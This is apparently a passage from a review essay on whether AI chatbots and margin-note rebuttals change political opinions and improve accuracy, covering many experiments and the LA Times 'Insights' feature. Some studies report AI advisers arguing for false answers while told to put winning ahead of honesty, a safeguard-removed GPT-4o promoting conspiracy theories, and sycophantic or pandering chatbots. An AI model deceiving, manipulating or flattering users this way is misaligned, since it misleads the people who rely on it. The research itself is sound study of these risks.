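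Walter's instructions gave the model different arguments for each side, which drew both towards the middle. The model was to tell people who wanted to cut aid that America spends fairly little, about 0.35 per cent of its GDP, and people who wanted to increase aid that America spends a lot, about $175 billion. Walter fact-checked the arguments, and both figures may well be right. But the two groups heard opposite descriptions of the same spending, and a participant who found out what the chatbot told the other side could reasonably feel misled. The chatbot made opinions more moderate by selecting arguments to persuade, the practice that made the third reader's autonomy doubtful in the earlier discussion.

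Walter's second experiment, on immigration, presented the same list of arguments in three ways. Some people chatted with GPT-4o, which argued from the list. Others talked to a human participant, who argued from it and was offered a $1 bonus for changing their mind. A third group only read it. Those who chatted with the model or read the list moved towards the middle. Those who talked to a human moved less, and their change wasn't statistically significant, but the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance. This experiment had no untreated group, so some of the movement may be ordinary drift, since people at the ends of a scale can only move inwards.

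Participants enjoyed the AI chats most, and the model made more arguments than the humans did, with a median of five per conversation against three. Within the AI chats, though, each extra argument went with slightly less movement towards the middle. Walter suspects that the later arguments added little and may have annoyed people. Or the model may have kept arguing with people who weren't going to change their minds.

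### Holding a view less firmly

People can become less sure of an opinion but still hold it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The model tried to strengthen their view on an issue such as housing or immigration, tried to weaken it, or discussed a non-political topic. Its attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them, while its attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

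Sevi and Mekik's conference abstract, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation, and that the loss persisted when the researchers asked again 10 to 21 days later. It lists 1,293 participants across both waves, so perhaps a third of the original sample didn't return.

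One explanation for the asymmetry is that confident people have little room to become more confident. If many people in this experiment started out nearly certain, as Velez and Liu's participants did, a model could lower their confidence much more than raise it. Another explanation is that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side. It may also be hard for a chatbot to reinforce a view by being agreeable, since *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that prompting models to be sycophantic or persuasive made no difference to the beliefs people formed.

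Other experiments show that AI can strengthen beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, so their belief could rise or fall. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies more highly than the one that debunked them.

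AI-written messages can also reinforce existing views. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people in total and found that messages written by language models changed readers' attitudes. The effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy, and Robb Willer, one of the researchers, worries that campaigns could use such messages to deepen divisions (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). An AI reading aid that attacked an article its reader already disliked could well make that reader more certain.

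Losing confidence helps people who were too sure of themselves but harms people who were right and had good reason to be confident.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

The motivational interview did badly in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, but a related method did better at Stanford. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper, describes two experiments with 5,000 participants on an online deliberation platform. In what the paper calls Socratic dialogue, the AI prompts people to spell out the arguments that support a position, without rebutting anything. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions on whether to restrict gun ownership on mental health grounds more than written reflection did, and more than AI help with managing emotions or correcting grammar.

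The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction in conversations about abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, especially on abortion. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which is better evidence than survey answers alone. An analysis of the conversations suggests that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved.

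The two sets of results may be compatible. Argyle and colleagues measured movement towards a position they had picked, and an interviewer who supplies no arguments has little means of pushing people towards it. The Stanford experiments counted movement away from the extremes, which people might make on their own once they start thinking about an issue.

If so, the software may account for only part of the effect. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a "street epistemologist" chatbot that encouraged believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on what they were unsure about. Their conviction weakened, but so did that of people who reflected without a chatbot. In the first Stanford experiment, however, the dialogue did have an advantage over reflective writing.

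The Stanford experiments also measured perceived agency, or how far people felt in control. Scores were equivalent across the conditions, which the researchers took to suggest that the dialogue preserved people's autonomy. This is weak evidence, because people's sense of having decided for themselves is a poor guide to whether they did. The equal scores show that a dialogue that changed opinions felt no more intrusive than grammar correction, which barely affects them. The dialogue may have respected people's judgement, or they may not have noticed its influence. Attitudes moderated most among people who had little confidence in their view to begin with, took their cues from political elites and rarely dealt with the other party. A less scrupulous questioner could probably lead the same people in a different direction.

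### Whether some people dig in

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, report a minority of participants whose responses an average can hide. They asked 336 Americans whether to raise or lower defence spending, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts about the budget, but one framed them to favour a cut, another framed them to favour an increase, and the third was neutral.

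Overall, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts resisted it, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. Wise and colleagues describe these people as reinforcing their original positions, and suggest that backfire may be less rare when a chatbot appeals to values that clash with the user's than when it corrects a fact.

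This is a reason to test the idea again, but not much more. Wise and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it covered a single issue. They began with 514 people and lost 178 to connection errors, conversations that were too short or unfinished surveys. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to give up, the results could be skewed in either direction. Some people will also give a more extreme answer the second time for no particular reason, so the number whose answers became more extreme has to be compared with the same number after a neutral chat.

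People whose values clash with an argument don't necessarily hold extreme views, since a mild conservative can dislike a pacifist argument as much as a fierce one does. Where researchers have looked directly at whether people with extreme views become entrenched, the results are mostly reassuring. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, 4.6 per cent of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved further from the middle, compared with 6.7 per cent of the control group, and people at both ends of the scale were about equally likely to move a long way towards the middle. The Stanford dialogue made people who began with extreme positions more moderate. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most polarised views of 1,035 people, and those views became less polarised in both experiments.

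### Who people think is arguing

Some people who wouldn't listen to an opponent may listen to an AI. In each experiment in *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave all participants the same argument against their own view, but told some that an AI had written it and others that a human had. Participants thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the human. This held even when the argument was about healthcare and the supposed human author was an expert on it.

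People also said they were more receptive to an argument against their view on vaccination when it came from an AI than from a social media influencer. On gun control, they felt about 4.5 points warmer towards the other side, on a 100-point scale, if they thought the message came from an AI rather than an advocacy group. But these are weak comparisons, because people tend not to trust influencers and advocacy groups much. Feeling receptive is also not the same as changing one's mind, and Lu and colleagues claim only preliminary evidence of that. Tormala told Walsh that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so an AI label may make people more open to bad arguments as well as good ones.

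Experiments that measured changes of opinion found less of an advantage. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy that few people argue over, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Support shifted by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between messages labelled as coming from an expert AI model, those labelled as coming from a human policy expert and those with no label. Older people, however, responded less when the label named an AI than when it named a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* likewise found no evidence that a debunking chatbot was less persuasive when researchers presented it as an expert and implied that it was human.

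In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as an AI made it less persuasive, the opposite of what they expected. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the same chatbot, labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who knew it was an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory, and those who thought it was human lost nearly twice as much. Participants who knew it was an AI also saw it as less neutral, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found.

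Part of the gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and suspicious people may be harder to persuade. But those 87 resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, so excluding them is less likely to explain the whole gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health feels more personal than other topics, and that people have become warier of language models after disappointing experiences and bad publicity. If they are right, experiments on AI labels will become outdated quickly. Gallegos and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which reflect attitudes in 2024.

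### Suspicion of bias, and warnings

People's suspicions about an AI's motives seem to matter more than a label that only identifies the author as an AI. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this message added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

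Without any message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, far more than the shifts in political opinion that Argyle and colleagues found. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34 per cent reversed their view without the message and 22 per cent did so with it.

In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest message seemed to express their suspicion by writing more and arguing back more, rather than by ignoring the chatbot or giving shorter answers. On average, their views still moved most of the distance that other participants' views did. Like the Fox News viewers who watched CNN, they discounted the source but still learned from it.

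Warnings can reduce the effect without mentioning a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. All participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with a model set up to change their minds. The warning cut the attitude change by about half, but this was only about 2 points out of 100 because attitudes on many topics changed little even without it. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no further difference. The warning had no significant effect on trust in AI generally, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages lowered it.

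These results are reasonably consistent if people tend to assume that an AI has no agenda. Lu and colleagues found that assumption among their participants, and both kinds of message contradict it. A company that tells readers its reading aid always argues against the article will probably change fewer minds. It should tell them anyway, because readers who know that someone selected the arguments can take that into account.

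However, a general warning may make readers resist good arguments as well as bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot defended the consensus of economists, so the people who resisted it ended up further from expert opinion. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a better warning would make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything. Putting expert opinion beside each rebuttal might help.

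### How long the change lasts

Walter contacted the Ukraine participants again about a month later, using a different account name, a new layout and unrelated filler questions so that they wouldn't recognise the study. About 70 per cent took part, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were still significantly closer to the middle. The loss of confidence after talking to GPT-4 was still present up to 21 days later. In the Stanford experiments, results on whether the effects lasted a month were mixed, and the effects hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed.

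For comparison, the meta-analysis *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools results from earlier studies of 77 treatments meant to reduce Americans' animosity towards the other party. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. In two further experiments, neither combining several treatments in one sitting nor repeating them over time made the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

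These figures measure dislike, so 5.4 points of animosity can't be compared directly with 3 points of opinion on immigration. They do show that a short treatment normally produces a change of a few points, with or without AI. They also make the one-month result on Ukraine look fairly durable. People may remember a fact about military aid but lose a warmer feeling towards opponents when they next read an angry headline. But a month isn't long, and the changes in opinion among Fox News viewers who switched to CNN had faded two months after the experiment.

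Changing people's opinions doesn't seem to reduce their dislike of their opponents much. After talking to Walter's persuasive chatbot, people felt no warmer towards those who disagreed with them about Ukraine, although they said they understood them better. Argyle and colleagues asked whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and deserving of respect, and found a clear improvement only in the conversations about schools, where the model often used tolerance as an argument.

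### From chats to notes in the margin

Much of this evidence comes from conversations, which researchers such as Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) see as a possible way for many more people to engage with opposing views. A note beside an article is only text, but it may persuade almost as well. Argyle and colleagues' single generic message was as effective as a conversation, and so was Walter's written list. Bai and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues also changed opinions with text alone. If new information causes most of the change in attitudes, a short, well-chosen rebuttal could change them too.

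In Walter's immigration experiment, people who read the list of arguments said afterwards that they understood the other side less well than before, while those who chatted with the model reported no such decline. A column of rebuttals might similarly moderate readers' opinions without helping them understand the people they disagree with.

The bigger difference is that participants in these experiments had to read the argument, and Walter included a question to check that they had. Newspaper readers can leave every rebuttal closed. If a rebuttal shifts the people who read it by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a quarter of readers open it, the average shift across all readers is 0.75 points. Comparing readers who open rebuttals with those who don't could also mislead, because those who open them may already have been more willing to change their minds.

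Another difference is that the model in most of these experiments argued against the participant's own view, while a margin note argues against an article that is itself meant to persuade the reader. Suppose a column on the minimum wage moves readers 4 points towards the columnist's view and the note moves them 3 points back. A survey before and after will show a shift of 1 point towards the columnist, and the note will seem to have failed. Measuring its effect requires a comparison with people who read the column alone.

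The effects of repeated exposure are the hardest to predict. Nearly everyone in these experiments had a single session, whereas someone who uses a reading aid might see several rebuttals a day for years. The failure of booster treatments against animosity is discouraging, but those treatments all had the same target, while each new article brings new facts on a different subject. Readers might learn a little from each rebuttal. They might also tire of the notes or come to suspect the company behind them, and the experiments on perceived bias suggest that such suspicion would weaken later rebuttals.

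Testing this directly would take a large trial. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example, a 3-point effect is d = 0.12, and a trial needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect it reliably. If three quarters of readers leave the rebuttal closed, the average effect falls to 0.75 points, or d = 0.03, and each group needs more than 17,000 people. Measuring everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably.

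## Whether counter-arguments bring readers closer to the truth

Experiments on polarisation usually count a move towards the middle of the scale as a success, but such a move makes a belief more accurate only if the truth lies in that direction. For example, it is true that people without symptoms can spread COVID-19. If one reader is 90 per cent sure of this and another gives it a 30 per cent chance, a conversation that leaves both at 50 per cent ends their disagreement, but it moves the first reader further from the truth and the second closer to it.

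The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between a person's confidence in a claim and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first reader's score goes from 0.01 to 0.25, and the second's from 0.49 to 0.25. They now agree completely, but their average score is still 0.25, so overall they are no more accurate than before the conversation.

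Researchers who want to measure accuracy need factual claims that someone has checked, because some questions have no right answer. Walter's chatbot, for example, drew people towards keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, but no fact settles how much a country ought to give. Researchers also need to test software that is sometimes wrong, because a reading aid that rebuts whatever is on the page will often be arguing against something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot reduced misconceptions about economics, but they had instructed it to defend the experts' view every time.

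### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested software that was wrong about half the time. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two examples were that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. The researchers kept only claims that a non-expert could plausibly get wrong.

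The researchers recruited 68 Americans as judges from a pool of 650. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and doubted that vaccines and masks work. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In 448 sessions, the judge then questioned a single AI adviser, GPT-4o, which argued a randomly assigned side over three rounds. In another 448, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. At the end, the judge answered again.

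The judges saw the arguments but not the sources behind them. The researchers gave the software web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false answer. They also told the single adviser that winning was its main objective, ahead of "absolute honesty". Few companies would give a reading aid such instructions, but an aid that has to rebut a true claim would likewise have only weak or misleading material to use.

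Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after they talked to one adviser. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with two sides than with one (p < 0.01). Judges in the debate sessions started nearly 2 points ahead, so the difference in improvement was closer to 8 points.

Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about 7 points with debate, but the single adviser lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups could be due to chance, since Rahman and colleagues' test of it gave p = 0.13.

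The debates also improved calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and accuracy and is better when lower, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a single adviser. Answering "50 per cent" to every claim would score 0.25, so the judges began slightly worse than that and became slightly better than it only after a debate. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after talking to the single adviser became about 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points after a debate.

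However, all the judges did the single-adviser sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practised and probably more careful judges. This may account for some of the debates' advantage, but the design gives no way to tell how much. These judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but skill at weighing arguments would show up only once the arguments began. ArguMentor's test had a similar flaw, since its readers also used the aid second.

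The order of the sessions doesn't affect comparisons among the single-adviser sessions, where the adviser took a randomly assigned side. These comparisons are better evidence of what a one-sided rebuttal does.

### An adviser who always disagrees

The 448 single-adviser sessions divide according to whether the judge's first answer was right and whether the adviser argued for or against it.

| Adviser's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
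|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Agreed with the judge | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Disagreed with the judge | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Disagreed with the judge | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |

An adviser who agreed made little difference to accuracy, which went from 60.0 to 61.3 per cent. A sycophantic assistant would probably have a similar effect.

The sessions with an adviser who disagreed are more like a reading aid that shows one-sided rebuttals to someone who believes the article. Right rebuttals corrected 62 of the judges' 83 wrong answers (about 75 per cent), while wrong rebuttals overturned 71 of their 140 right answers (about 51 per cent). Although right rebuttals succeeded more often, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent because the judges had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

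The difference between 71 answers lost and 62 gained could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that constant disagreement did no good than that it did harm. The 71 lost answers are still worrying. Some of those judges had probably guessed right the first time and had little reason to keep their answers, but others may have been argued out of something they knew, which Fantl warns against.

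If the same rates held, an adviser who always disagreed would help only readers who start out right on less than about 60 per cent of claims. Let *p* be the share of claims that a reader gets right at first. After a rebuttal to every answer, the share becomes 0.493*p* + 0.747(1 − *p*), which is larger than *p* only when *p* is below 0.747/(0.747 + 0.507), or about 0.60.

This threshold is calculated from the published rates; Rahman and colleagues don't report it. With so few sessions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55 to 65 per cent. The same calculation gives 56 per cent for the mainstream judges and 65 per cent for the sceptics. In the sessions where the adviser disagreed, the mainstream judges started above their threshold, at 65.5 per cent, and got worse, while the sceptics started below theirs, at 59.8 per cent, and improved.

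The published figures also imply that judges kept about 85 per cent of their right answers in the debates and corrected about 45 per cent of their wrong ones. A debate is therefore worse at correcting mistakes than a right rebuttal on its own, as one would expect when another debater is defending the mistake. But it destroys far fewer right answers. Applying both sets of rates to readers who know more or less to begin with gives these projections:

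| Right at first | After a rebuttal to every answer | After a two-sided debate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 61% |
| 60% | 59% | 69% |
| 80% | 54% | 77% |

One-sided rebuttals bring readers closer to the truth on balance only when those readers are wrong about more than half of the claims. The best-informed reader loses the most accuracy from them, and loses a little even from a debate.

Real readers wouldn't follow these projections exactly. People who are right 80 per cent of the time presumably know something about the subject, and would resist bad rebuttals better than the judges did. The claims were also unusually hard to judge, and a margin note is less forceful than three rounds of argument with software. All of these differences would make wrong rebuttals less damaging, though the shorter format would also make correct ones less effective.

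Designers can do a lot to meet the threshold, because it applies only to the claims that the aid rebuts. Suppose a reader is right about 80 claims out of 100, and an aid rebuts 18 of the 20 mistakes and 8 of the 80 true beliefs. At the rates above, the reader would correct about 13 mistakes and give up about 4 true beliefs, and so end up right about 89 claims. An aid that rebutted all 100 claims, which is much closer to ArguMentor's design, would leave the same reader right about 54.

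To choose well, an aid must be able to tell which claims are false. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates, and it was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when they gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and let the debaters see this profile. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. But a company would still need to test its aid on claims already known to be true or false before assuming that it chooses well.

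### Why conspiracy believers change their minds

By this reasoning, an adviser who always disagrees should be most helpful to people who are nearly always wrong about the subject. Believers in conspiracy theories are probably the clearest case. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why conversations with AI change these believers' minds. The same researchers showed in 2024 that such conversations have large effects (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments) that last at least two months.

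The new experiments followed the same procedure with 2,193 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. A language model restated the belief in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The results include only people who gave it at least 50. An AI then argued with them about it, and they rated the sentence again.

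In the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants, the standard conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a fall of 10.9 points. For other participants, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

- When people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.
- When the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9.
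- When the AI had instructions to inform people instead of persuading them, it fell by 11.6.
- When the AI kept its replies to about half the usual length, it fell by 13.8.
- When the AI had to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, it fell by only 3.8.

Only the version without evidence was detectably weaker than the standard conversation. The groups were fairly small, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the whole effect. Tone and framing may have a small effect that it missed.

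The transcripts fit this explanation. In most versions of the conversation, the AI made about 13 specific factual claims, for example that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. In the version without evidence, it made fewer than one on average and relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. People who changed their minds also mostly credited the facts and logic, although people aren't always good at explaining why they changed.

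The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic. A single written message lowered it by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58 to 101 per cent.

That is encouraging for notes in the margin, but the AI wrote each message in reply to the reasons the participant had just given. A margin note addresses the columnist's reasons, and a reader may believe the columnist's conclusion for different ones. For example, a note about a columnist's statistics won't address the reason of someone who distrusts vaccines because of a relative's illness.

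Across this and the earlier experiments, belief fell by about 10.7 points more than in the control group even among people with fairly low trust in AI. It also fell among people whose friends and family also believed the theory. However, it fell somewhat less among people who remembered earlier counter-arguments as weak, as inoculation theory predicts. The evidence for this difference is slight, and people who are hard to persuade may simply remember every opposing argument as weak. But it is a reason to worry about reading aids that produce many poor rebuttals.

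These changes count as gains in accuracy if the theories are false, as many popular ones are, though not all. For a false theory the accurate rating was 0, and participants started around 80, so becoming more moderate also made them more accurate. The typical participant became less sure of the theory but didn't reject it. In the second experiment the average after the conversation was 65.9, still on the believing side. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

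Evidence seems to persuade people whether or not it is sound, so a reading aid's effect on accuracy depends on how often it is right. The experiments in *Just the Facts* compared evidence with no evidence, and the AI was nearly always on the right side, so they don't show that people respond only to good evidence. The advisers who overturned half of the judges' right answers about COVID-19 also cited evidence. An earlier experiment with GPT-4o found that a chatbot without its safeguards can raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it can lower it.

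### False balance

If an aid is often wrong, showing both sides is safer than showing one. But showing both sides can also mislead readers through false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. The debates about COVID-19 gave the right and the wrong answer equal time, which helped judges who were right about 63 per cent of the time. By the projection above, equal time would slightly harm readers who were already right about 80 per cent of the claims. Even Mill, who wanted people to hear objections, made an exception for mathematics.

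The Los Angeles Times ran into this problem within a day of launching "Insights" on 3 March 2025. In *A letter to readers*, the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong (2025), introduced the feature as a way to see "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives" beside an article. Insights appears on some articles labelled "Voices", which include opinion columns, commentary and reviews. A reader who clicks the button gets a rating of the article's politics from left to right, a summary of its argument, and a list of different views on the topic.

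The AI companies Perplexity and Particle supply the technology. According to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, no editor or journalist checks the results before readers see them.

Gustavo Arellano wrote one of the first columns to carry the feature, marking 100 years since Anaheim, California, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. He called this an example of how to fight tyranny and white supremacy. Under "Different views on the topic", Insights added a note that local histories occasionally treat the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". A second note cited critics who think that dwelling on the Klan distracts from Anaheim's present identity as a diverse city. After a New York Times reporter drew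 attention to the notes, the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column.

The paper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, defended the first note at a staff meeting a month later. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes him as saying that it "did not defend the KKK", but that its wording was so roundabout that people misread it. He was annoyed that other media had reported that it defended the Klan. Arellano himself pointed out that news reports had left off the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat", which can be read as criticising those local histories. According to Futurism, the notes' claims weren't exactly wrong.

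Becerra's defence is a good answer to the charge that the AI praised the Klan, but a weaker answer to the charge of false balance, because an accurate note can still mislead. Some local histories may well play down the Klan's racism, but the note presented that view as the other side of an argument without indicating how well the evidence supports it. The heading probably made false balance more likely, because a list of "different views" has to include something even when a column's main point has hardly any serious opponents.

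The problem with other notes was only that they gave too little argument. Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) gives the example of a column about possible cuts to the federal agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere. The opposing view was that supporters of President Trump "say it aligns with broader efforts to shrink government". Readers learn from this that some people disagree with the columnist, but it isn't a structured counter-argument, because it doesn't answer a specific claim or give grounds for thinking the columnist is mistaken. If Costello and colleagues are right about what persuades people, notes like this will change few minds in either direction.

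The political rating may influence readers who should ignore it. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that it makes columns less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who might have accepted a column's argument now has to accept it from the "left". The rating has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, and it can also describe a column oddly. Insights rated a column by Matt K. Lewis, who describes himself as a Reagan Republican, as "center-left", apparently because it criticised Trump. Lewis was amused by the label but liked the feature overall, and told the Associated Press that its counterpoints were "very fair".

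Soon-Shiong's stated aims were a variety of views and less division. He said that presenting only one side creates "an echo chamber" and that the country has "got to stop being so polarized". Some critics think he really wants to please Trump, which he denies. But even by his own account, accuracy isn't one of the feature's aims. *L.A. Times Insights*, the newspaper's description of the feature, states that the analysis "makes no judgment on the quality" of an article or its viewpoint. A newspaper might consider this fair, but it doesn't help readers who can't already tell a strong objection from a weak one.

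The paper could reduce false balance while still including other views. Editors could check the notes before publication, though this would take time and money. The software could leave the list empty when it finds no serious objection. A line on how expert opinion divides would also help.

The paper removed Insights only from Arellano's column. It also dropped Soon-Shiong's plan for a separate "bias meter", to Becerra's relief. In April 2025 Insights was still running on other opinion pieces, though not on news stories. In July 2026 the paper's page about it was still online, with a request for feedback. When the Associated Press asked how readers were responding to the feature, the paper's management didn't reply.

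## Whether readers choose to see counter-arguments

A rebuttal can help only the readers who open it, and people often prefer to read what they already agree with, a tendency called selective exposure. Unlike biased assimilation, selective exposure can keep people from seeing opposing evidence at all. What people say they want is also a poor guide to what they will use. People liked ArguMentor's debate feature, for example, but seldom used it.

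### Asking for one's own side

People who use a search engine choose what to type and which results to open. A chatbot largely removes the second choice, because it draws on several sources and writes a single answer. That could expose people to more views. But people also write to a chatbot more freely, and their questions can include their opinions.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay on it. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary search page, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

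The researchers calculated the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that favoured the opposite view. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points on the search page, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each with the chatbots, so they asked roughly half a query more for their own side than for the other. One person began a question about student debt by complaining that American colleges were greedy.

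However, this measure leaves out clicks. People on the search page opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Excluding neutral articles, this is a lean of about 15 per cent towards their own side, similar to the lean in the chatbot users' questions. The chatbots may therefore have shifted selective exposure from clicking to asking as much as they increased it.

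People's opinions hardly changed in any of the three groups, and their essays favoured their original views to the same degree. The groups did differ in how much they agreed with two new articles they read at the end, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users rated their agreement with the article on their own side about 1.8 points higher than with the other, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used the search page. Sharma and colleagues count this as polarisation, but people can judge the other side's article more harshly without their own opinion becoming more extreme.

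The second experiment added 148 people, who used a chatbot that either shared their view or opposed it. The lean in their questions was 42.9 points with the agreeing chatbot and 12.3 with the opposing one, compared with 15.6 for people who used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment. Agreement therefore seems to encourage people to ask for more of the same. The opposing chatbot did little to make people's questions more balanced, although it did make their essays more balanced. People who used the agreeing chatbot also moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral group just missed statistical significance. The neutral group is also a weaker comparison because the researchers had recruited it earlier.

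These experiments used a 2023 model, and later work has tested related questions. *AI Pandering* (2026) raises the concern that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt each answer to the user's earlier messages and so could tailor political information to the user's beliefs. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters order candidates by preference. AI search results that favoured one side had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller one. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. But the researchers decided which side each person's results favoured, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have looked for that side themselves.

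Counter-arguments are harder to avoid when they appear as notes in the margin, because the reader doesn't have to ask for them. With the question-answering feature in a tool such as ArguMentor, a reader can still choose to ask only for facts that support what they already think.

### What people look at

Even when both sides are on the screen, people may read only one. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 40 people in a university laboratory as they explored controversial topics, such as universal basic income. Each person used two systems, in random order. One was a search tool that listed arguments for and against in two columns. In the other, GPT-4 wrote a debate between characters with different professions, and participants could choose which characters took part.

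According to the latest version of the paper, people spent about 52 per cent of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debate and 54 per cent in the two columns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate also did not move people further from their original beliefs than the columns did. The average shift was small with both systems, and the median was zero.

The experiment had no condition without an aid, so it can't show that either system failed to help. With only 37 people in the main comparison, it could also have missed a small difference. And people who know a device is tracking their eyes may read counter-arguments more dutifully than they would at home.

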